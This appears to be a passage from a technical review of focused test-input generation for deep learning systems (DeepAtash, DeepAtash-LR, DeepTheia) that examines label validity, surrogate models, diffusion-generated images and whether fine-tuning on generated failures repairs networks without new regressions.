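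The counts include only inputs on which the system fails. DeepAtash discards the rest, so its output can't show whether the system fails on 1% or 90% of the inputs in the target cell. Estimating that rate requires keeping the correctly handled inputs too, and the estimate will still be skewed because the search favours difficult inputs. A count of zero also doesn't prove that a cell is infeasible, because the search may have found only inputs there that the system handles correctly.

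### When every test needs a simulation

Testing a road takes minutes, compared with milliseconds for a digit, because a simulated car has to drive along it. In *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024) ran DeepAtash on three targets for roads. It found no failing road in or next to any of them in 60 ten-hour runs.

Their new version, DeepAtash-LR, replaces most simulations with a surrogate model, a cheap formula that approximates the simulator's results. "LR" stands for linear regression:

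ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The x values describe the points that define the road, ŷ is the predicted result, and training sets the β values. The program simulates every road in the first part of the run and uses the results to train three such formulas, which predict the car's average position in the lane, how much its steering varies, and how close it comes to leaving the lane. Other features, such as the number of turns, need no prediction because they come directly from the shape of the road.

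After that, DeepAtash-LR simulates a road only if the formulas predict that it falls in or next to the target cell. It uses the simulated results to decide whether to add the road to the archive. A wrong prediction can waste a simulation or cause the program to overlook a good road, but it can't put a road in the archive with false measurements.

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested DeepAtash-LR on eight targets. In ten hours it found an average of 3.8 failing roads in the target cell, compared with 0.06 for DeepHyperion-CS. The paper reports a 60-fold improvement, but this ratio is very uncertain because DeepHyperion-CS found only about five such roads in all of its runs. The more important result is that DeepAtash-LR found at least one such road for seven of the eight targets.

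DeepAtash-LR averaged 4.7 and 7.2 failing roads in two of the three empty cells. It found none in the third, which combined the number of turns with the variation in steering. Poor predictions may be part of the reason it found none there. On random roads, the formula for steering was off by 27.8 units on average. If the cells were as wide as on the earlier DeepHyperion-CS maps, about 8.5 units, an error of that size would misplace a road by more than three cells. The formula for lane position was off by 2.1 units, about the width of one cell.

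Generating roads is slow even with the surrogate. At 3.8 failing roads per ten hours, generating 200 for one cell would take about 520 hours. The actual time may be lower, because the archive could record at most ten roads per run.

### Altering photographs

A photograph has no short list of points to shift, so DeepTheia alters photographs with a diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to images and having a network predict the noise:

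L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise added during training, xₜ is the noisy image after t steps, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. To make an image, the model starts from noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts. DeepTheia gives the model a photograph as well as a phrase such as "A photo of pizza", so the result resembles the photograph but differs in detail. It then places the new image on the map the same way DeepHyperion does.

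Zohdinasab and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model, on all the ImageNet training photographs of the class they wanted to alter. They tested two classes, pizzas and teddy bears, in three-hour runs that each started from 100 photographs.

DeepTheia's generated images filled fewer cells than ImageNet's existing training photographs. The generated pizza images filled an average of 146 or 185 cells, depending on which network supplied the axes, while the training photographs of pizza filled 276 or 272. The generated teddy bear images filled 159 to 164 cells, compared with 229 to 251 for the training photographs. These counts don't show how many of the cells were new. The comparison is also uneven, because each class has about 1,300 training photographs and the search started from only 100. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that DeepTheia closes coverage gaps in photographs,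 although it found many images that the classifier got wrong.

### Does the inherited label still fit?

A generated digit keeps the label of its seed. If the search has changed a 5 so much that people would read it as a 6, a network that classifies it as a 6 is right, but the program records a misbehaviour. This could easily happen with bold 5s like those DeepHyperion generated, in which thick strokes closed part of the digit into a circle.

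DeepHyperion-CS and DeepAtash guard against such changes by limiting how far a digit may move from its seed. They compare the two images pixel by pixel and reject the new one if the distance

distance = √( Σ (new pixel − old pixel)² )

is 2 or more. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white uses up the whole allowance. Changing 50 pixels by 0.28 each uses up almost as much. Four white pixels in the right place might close the loop that turns a 5 into a 6, while 50 slightly brighter pixels along the strokes might only make the same 5 bolder. The limit therefore can't guarantee the label. A stricter one would be safer, but it would also keep the digits closer to their seeds and put more empty cells out of reach.

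Mislabeled inputs make up a larger share of the failures a search finds than of the inputs it generates. Suppose a program alters 10,000 digits and keeps their original labels, but 200 of them (2%) now look like a different digit to people. If the network classifies these 200 as people would, the program wrongly counts all of them as failures. If the network also misclassifies 3% of the other 9,800, that adds 294 real failures. The mislabeled digits then make up about 40% of the apparent failures.

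DeepHyperion-CS reduces this effect slightly by treating all margins below −0.1 as equal. A digit that the network confidently reads as a 6 therefore can't displace one that it barely misreads, but it can still displace a 5 that the network reads correctly.

For reviews, DeepAtash checks that the number of positive and negative words has not changed by more than five. It can also check that their balance has stayed roughly the same, but Zohdinasab and colleagues did not use this check in their experiments. Counting words doesn't catch a synonym that fits another sense of the word, as when "a cool film" becomes "a chilly film". Repeating a sentence lengthens a review and usually preserves its opinion, but the result isn't much like a real long review.

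The researchers inspected a set of DeepAtash's inputs by hand and found them all valid and correctly labelled. They don't say how many they inspected, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If they looked at 50 inputs and found no errors, up to 7% of the rest could still be invalid or mislabelled (Wilson interval, 95% confidence).

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2023) examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic checkers and 220 human assessors. They counted an input as valid if it was recognisable as part of the system's domain, such as a digit of any kind. The checkers accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but valid inputs did not always keep their labels. For example, a 5 altered into a clear 6 would still count as valid.

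A developer cannot leave the checking to software, because the automatic checkers matched human judgement only 78% of the time. If 84% of generated inputs are usable, a developer who needs 200 would need to generate about 240 and have people check them all, which would take four hours at a minute each. Manual checking is practical for a few target cells, but not for the thousands of misread digits that DeepHyperion produces in an hour.

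For photographs, Zohdinasab and colleagues rely on the phrase given to the diffusion model to guarantee the label, because they say it ensures that the class appears in the image. This claim is too strong, since a diffusion model can fail to follow its instructions, and a picture can contain a pizza while mainly showing something else. Their study with human workers doesn't settle this, because they asked which images looked alike, not whether the images showed the right object.

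Simulated roads largely avoid the problem because the test checks whether the car stays in its lane, which requires no label. DeepAtash-LR only has to check that the road fits within the simulator's map, doesn't cross itself, and starts and ends in different places. A road can pass these checks and still have a bend too sharp for any car at that speed. A developer could run the simulator's autopilot on each road where the tested system fails and discard the roads that the autopilot can't drive either.

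### Can a generator supply what its training data lack?

A generator trained on the development data tends to reproduce the gaps in that data. If it copied the distribution perfectly, a feature value found in one of every 10,000 training images would be equally rare in the generated images, and 200 examples would again require about two million images. Zohdinasab and colleagues describe this dependence on a representative training set as a drawback of variational autoencoders and similar generators. A search can steer such a generator towards rare values, but only those it can produce.

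A missing combination of feature values is easier to generate than a missing value. If the training images include many cyclists and plenty of snow, a generator may have learned to draw both and could draw a cyclist in snow. If they include no snow, a generator trained only on those images has no examples of snow to learn from.

Stable Diffusion may be able to draw a kind of pizza that ImageNet lacks, because its developers trained it on a huge collection of captioned images from the web. But Udandarao and colleagues found that large web collections tend to lack the same concepts. The further training on ImageNet's pizzas is also meant to keep the new images close in style to the old ones. DeepTheia's prompt names only the class. A developer who knows what is missing could add it to the prompt, for example by asking for a pizza on a dark table, but would then have to check that the image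 shows one.

An automatic validity check can discard an input that a generator has produced for an empty cell. A filter like the one Dola and colleagues use may reject a valid image of a rare case along with the invalid ones, so human judgement is hardest to replace for empty cells.

Programs that shift points don't learn from the development data, so they can make a stroke thinner or a bend sharper than any in the training set. But they can only produce what the points can describe. Shifting the outline of a 7 slightly won't add the crossbar that many Europeans write. The road generator can draw any number of bends, but it couldn't have produced the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars drove into unless someone had first added cones to the simulator.

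## Does retraining on new inputs repair the failures?

Once developers have inputs for a sparse or empty cell, they usually fine-tune the network, which means training it further on data that include those inputs. In experiments with feature maps, fine-tuned networks handled most of the generated inputs on which they had previously failed. But none of these experiments tested the network on natural inputs from the target cell, and in one of them the network got worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

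### What the fine-tuning experiments found

Zohdinasab and colleagues collected the failing inputs that DeepAtash had found in or next to each target cell and split them in half. They added one half to the original training set and trained the network for six more passes through the data for digits and five for film reviews. They then tested it on the other half and on the original test set. They repeated the fine-tuning ten times for each run of DeepAtash.

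Zohdinasab and colleagues also split DeepTheia's failing images in half. For driving, Zohdinasab and colleagues trained on 80% of the failing roads from DeepAtash-LR and tested on the other 20%. The ranges in the table cover the different pairs of axes:

| System | Source of new inputs | Generated inputs, after | Original test set, before | Original test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepAtash | 99.02–99.92% | 99.11% | 99.23–99.24% |
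| Reviews | DeepAtash | 97.35–99.47% | 88.19% | 89.56–89.58% |
| Digits | DeepTheia | 99.59–99.96% | 99.25% | 99.27% |
| Photographs | DeepTheia | 51.16–63.33% | 79.17–79.22% | 76.58–76.73% |
| Driving | DeepAtash-LR | 57–75% | 100% | 93–100% |

Before fine-tuning, every system scored 0% on the generated inputs. The driving figures are the share of roads that the car completed, and the original driving test set has ten random roads.

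DeepHyperion-CS is not in the table because Zohdinasab and colleagues did not report retraining a network on its inputs. They measured training-set expansion by counting the cells that it filled and the training set did not. On the map of roads by steering variation and sharpest bend, all the new failures were in cells without training roads. On the map by lane position and number of turns, nearly half were in cells that already had training roads. Adding roads only to the empty cells would therefore leave many of the known failures on that map without new training examples.

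### Why a rise from 0% is hard to interpret

The networks started at 0% because DeepAtash discards every input the network handles correctly. Almost any change to the network would raise that score. Suppose a developer trains another digit network from a different random start, without any generated digits, and it correctly reads 40% of the digits the original network misread. The rise from 0% to 40% would reflect ordinary variation between networks. To measure this effect, the researchers would have to repeat the extra training on the original data alone, but they report no such comparison.

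DeepAtash found about 41 failing digits per run in or next to the target cell. If the researchers split each run separately, they added about 20 of these to a training set of 60,000, an increase of 0.03%. So few digits may have been enough because the two halves were very similar. Both came from the same search, and two altered copies of one handwritten 5 could have ended up in different halves.

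All the generated digits were also 5s, and all the generated reviews were positive. A network could therefore score 100% on the held-out digits by labeling every bold, nearly closed shape a 5. If it misclassified real 6s in that cell, the held-out digits wouldn't reveal the problem, and the original test set might not either, because it would contain few digits there.

### Small gains on ordinary inputs

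Zohdinasab and colleagues were surprised that fine-tuning also improved accuracy on the original test sets. They suggest that training on under-represented feature combinations may have helped the networks generalise, but there are simpler explanations.

For digits, the fine-tuned network classified about 12 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. DeepAtash had made its digits by altering 5s from that test set, so the network had been trained on close copies of some test images, with the correct label. This could account for part of the gain.

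For reviews, the gain was about 350 of 25,000. Copying can't explain most of that, because each run supplied only about 13 generated reviews for training. The extra passes through the original training reviews are a more likely cause. Here too, repeating the extra training without the generated reviews would show how much those reviews contributed.

The digit results from DeepTheia also cast doubt on a general benefit from retraining. That network's accuracy rose from 99.25% to 99.27%, which is two more images classified correctly. The fine-tuned digit networks in both studies ended between 99.23% and 99.27%, so the size of the gain depended mostly on the network's starting accuracy.

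### Losses on photographs

Fine-tuning lowered the photograph classifier's accuracy on its original test set by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The classifier misclassified about 208 of every 1,000 photographs before fine-tuning and about 233 or 234 afterwards. Zohdinasab and colleagues report no significant drop, but the loss is at least about 80 times the standard deviation across repeated fine-tuning runs (0.02 to 0.03 points), so it is not due to chance. Whether it matters in practice depends on how the classifier is used.

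The fine-tuning procedure is the likely cause. ImageNet's training set was too large for the researchers to reuse in full, so they built a small balanced set. For every ten generated pizzas, they added ten real photographs from each of the other 999 classes. They trained the network on this mix for 15 passes. The network had originally learned from more than a million photographs, but the new mix had only about ten images per class and, as described, no real pizzas.

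As a simpler alternative, the researchers generated ten images by prompting Stable Diffusion with "A photo of pizza", without using a feature map or selecting for failures, and fine-tuned the network with the same procedure. Accuracy on the original test set fell from 79.19% to 76.68%, almost exactly as much as with DeepTheia's images. Generated images don't always reduce accuracy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) cites work by Azizi and colleagues in which adding images from a diffusion model to ImageNet consistently improved accuracy.

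The paper gives the accuracy on the plainly generated pizzas as 0.58% before fine-tuning and 0.66% afterwards. These figures are probably fractions, meaning 58% and 66%. The researchers say the improvement is small because simple prompts tend to produce images that are easy to classify, which doesn't fit an accuracy below 1%. The reported standard deviation of 0.16 doesn't fit such a low accuracy either. Each test has at most ten images, so any score above zero is at least 10%, and scores averaging 0.58% would have a standard deviation of at least 2.3 points.

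If the figures are fractions, the comparison is weak evidence about the benefit of DeepTheia's search. The network fine-tuned on DeepTheia's images correctly classified 51% or 63% of the held-out DeepTheia images, and the network fine-tuned on plain images correctly classified 66% of the held-out plain images. But the original network had misclassified all of DeepTheia's images, so the two test sets were not equally hard. Testing both networks on the same real photographs of unusual pizzas would be a fairer comparison.

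DeepTheia's results also varied widely around their 63% average, with a standard deviation of 28 points. A developer who fine-tuned the network once could easily have gotten a result near 35% or 90%.

### Better steering predictions, but not better driving

The driving network predicts a steering angle from a camera image. After fine-tuning, its mean squared error on the ten random roads fell from 0.0006 to 0.0003. Judged by its predictions alone, it improved on ordinary roads as well as on the generated ones.

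In the simulator, however, the car completed all ten roads before fine-tuning and an average of 93% to 100% of them afterwards. The network fine-tuned on roads chosen by their sharpest bend and number of turns scored lowest. Zohdinasab and colleagues describe this as minimal regression and statistically comparable to the original score, but failing on 7% of ordinary roads would be serious for a lane-keeping system. Ten roads are also too few to rule out a larger loss, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28% (Wilson interval, 95% confidence).

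Average prediction error is a poor substitute for testing how the system drives the car. A small steering error at the wrong moment can take the car out of its lane, while many larger errors on a straight road may do no harm.

After retraining, the car completed 63% of the held-out generated roads on average, up from none before. DeepAtash-LR produced only about five failing roads per run in or next to the target, so if the researchers split each run separately, the 20% they held out was about one road per run.

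### Retraining judged on real images

Studies of terrain recognition test retraining more fairly because they evaluate the retrained networks on real images. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) introduces DESIGNATE, a program that searches a simulator for road and Martian scenes in which a network labels the terrain badly. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of image generator, then makes the simulated scenes look real. Retraining on the resulting images improved the network's performance on real-world images. Plain simulator images and images in which a GAN had changed only the weather were less effective.

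*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) applies a related program, ORBIT, to images of Mars. The researchers retrained the network for 100 passes over the AI4Mars training set plus the images from one search run. They measured the average overlap between the network's predicted regions and the correct ones on the AI4Mars test set. Three versions of ORBIT that search without correct labels produced effective training images.

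Making a simulated image more realistic can also make its labels wrong. The simulator labels which pixels show rock or sand, but CycleGAN, one of the GANs, learns without using those labels. The researchers warn that its images may no longer match them, so training on these images could teach the network to draw a boundary in the wrong place.

These results are better evidence of a practical benefit than a score on more images from the same generator. But an average over a whole test set doesn't show whether the network improved in the cells where it had failed. If a rare kind of terrain occurs in only a few test images, a general improvement in recognising sand could hide a complete failure on that terrain.

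### Real data, generated data or both?

Adding real data to a sparse cell can improve accuracy there without a visible loss elsewhere. When Asudeh and colleagues added records of Hispanic women to their training data, accuracy on that group rose with diminishing gains, while overall accuracy didn't change.

Recent studies of rare classes mostly support mixing generated images with real ones. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapted diffusion models to rare classes using a few real images. Adding the generated images consistently improved detection of the rare class over training on real data alone. A classifier trained without real examples of that class still detected a reasonable share of cases, but it performed worse overall than one trained on the mix. The researchers warn that too many generated images may distort the training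 distribution.

Suppose a developer has ten real images of a rare disease, all from one hospital, and generates 1,000 variants of them. The network may learn the hospital's lighting along with the disease, because all 1,010 images share it.

A developer can find the point at which more generated images stop helping by adding them in steps. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) uses this design to study rare disorders that affect the face. The researchers started with 1,289 real images and added 433, 866, 1,298 or 1,727 generated ones, so the generated share rose from 25% to 57%. Each larger set included all the images from the smaller one, so a change in performance between steps can't come from a completely new selection. They trained with three random seeds but always used the same generated images, so the variation between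 seeds doesn't show how much the result depends on which images the generator produced.

Another way to compare the two sources is to vary the amount of real data. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes chest X-ray classifiers trained on generated images and then on 1%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the real training data. These six amounts, four sets of generated images and two ways of initialising the network made 48 combinations for each evaluation dataset. If a classifier trained on generated images and 30% of the real data did as well on a rare group as one trained on all the real data alone, a developer could estimate how much data collection the generator saves.

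Generated images are most likely to help when they add information that the training set lacks. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) discusses diffusion models trained on outside image collections, including unlabelled images from the setting where the system would be used. Developers used these models to generate examples of groups with few labelled images. Classifiers trained on a mix of real and generated images performed more consistently across demographic groups and better at new clinical sites. Developers are in a similar position after release, when they have many operational inputs but few labels. But the benefit may depend on having those inputs, so the result doesn't show that a generator can replace them.

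Finding more real images may work better than generating synthetic ones. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* cites an earlier study in which real images retrieved from existing collections could outperform generated ones as training data. If a large collection already contains cyclists in snow, a developer should try searching it before using a generator trained on similar images.

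### New failures behind a better average

Even when accuracy rises, an update can break inputs that used to work. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

new accuracy = old accuracy + share of positive flips − share of negative flips

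*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy. One causes a negative flip in one of ten inputs, the other in three of ten. The updates would seem equally safe if judged only by average accuracy.

The same applies to the digit network. It misread 89 test images before fine-tuning with DeepAtash and about 77 afterwards. Fine-tuning may have fixed 12 images and broken none, but it could also have fixed all 89 and broken 77 others. The number broken is probably much closer to zero than to 77, but the accuracy figures alone can't rule out new failures.

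Developers would like to spot negative flips without labelling any data. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. One idea was that the more an update changes the model's output or internal representation for an input, the more likely a correct answer is to become wrong. No signal worked universally. This makes sense because a successful repair also has to change the model's output.

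Some methods are designed to prevent new failures during the update. The margin-preserving method trains the updated classifier to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes NeuRecover, which changes only a small number of the network's weights to avoid breaking cases the network already handles correctly. The researchers tried a simplified version on a company's car images. They note that ordinary retraining needs suitable data and doesn't always correct the intended defect. Both methods still need to be tested on inputs not used in the repair.

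### A test that would settle the question

After fine-tuning the digit reader to handle thin, broken strokes on pencilled forms, a developer should test the repair on newly collected forms. People should label every digit from those forms that falls in the target cell, without seeing either network's answers. The digits should include all ten classes and come from people whose handwriting was not used in training. If the developer chose only digits that the old network misread, that network's accuracy would again start at an artificial 0%.

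Ten digits from one writer are less informative than one digit from each of ten writers. For n digits with m from each writer, a standard approximation for the number of independent examples is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results for the same writer. If 20 people each contribute ten digits and ρ is 0.5, the 200 digits provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. For medical images or driving scenes, the developer would group the inputs by patient or by journey instead.

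With 200 digits from 200 writers, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | New network correct | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network correct | 90 | 10 |
| Old network wrong | 80 | 20 |

Accuracy in the cell would have risen from 50% to 85% (95% interval 79% to 89%). That would be good evidence of an improvement, but the developer would still need to examine the 10 new failures. If all of them were 6s that the new network classifies as 5s, retraining would have moved part of the problem from one digit to another.

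To learn what caused the improvement, the developer should also train comparison networks for the same number of passes. One would use only the old data, and the other three would add generated digits, the same number of real digits, or both. Training each version from several random starts would show whether the differences are larger than ordinary variation.

Using generated digits for the final test as well would be easier, but the developer would have to show that they measure performance accurately. CompDiff's evaluation includes such a check. The researchers measured a classifier's performance in rare demographic cells on a large set of real X-rays, then compared that figure with estimates from a small real test set and from generated images. An empty cell has no large real set to compare with, so success in other cells would be only indirect evidence that generated inputs give accurate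 estimates there.

The regression check has to cover the other cells separately, because the cells with the most inputs would dominate a single average. Neighbouring cells and easily confused classes deserve the most attention, since negative flips typically occur near the boundaries between classes. As in the example of the cyclist in snow, ruling out a rate of new failures above 1% takes 299 independent inputs with no new failures. Few sparse cells have that many inputs, so a repair in one sparse cell could cause failures in another that the developer can't detect.

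Comparing the two networks on unlabelled operational inputs reduces the amount of labelling needed. An input on which they agree can't be a flip in either direction, so people only have to label the disagreements. For example, if the networks disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs, 200 labels are enough to count every flip. The target cell still needs full labels, because this comparison misses inputs that both networks get wrong in the same way.

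The developer can then weigh the gain in the cell against losses elsewhere. If the repair raises accuracy in the cell by G points and lowers it by R points on all other inputs, overall accuracy improves only if the cell's share of operational inputs is greater than

R / (G + R)

If DeepTheia's better result carried over to real photographs, with G at 63 and R at 2.6, the repair would raise overall accuracy only when photographs in the target cell made up more than about 4% of the inputs. At 1%, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.9 points. A developer might still accept that loss if mistakes in the target cell were far more harmful than mistakes elsewhere, but a fine-tuning procedure without the 2.6-point loss would be better.
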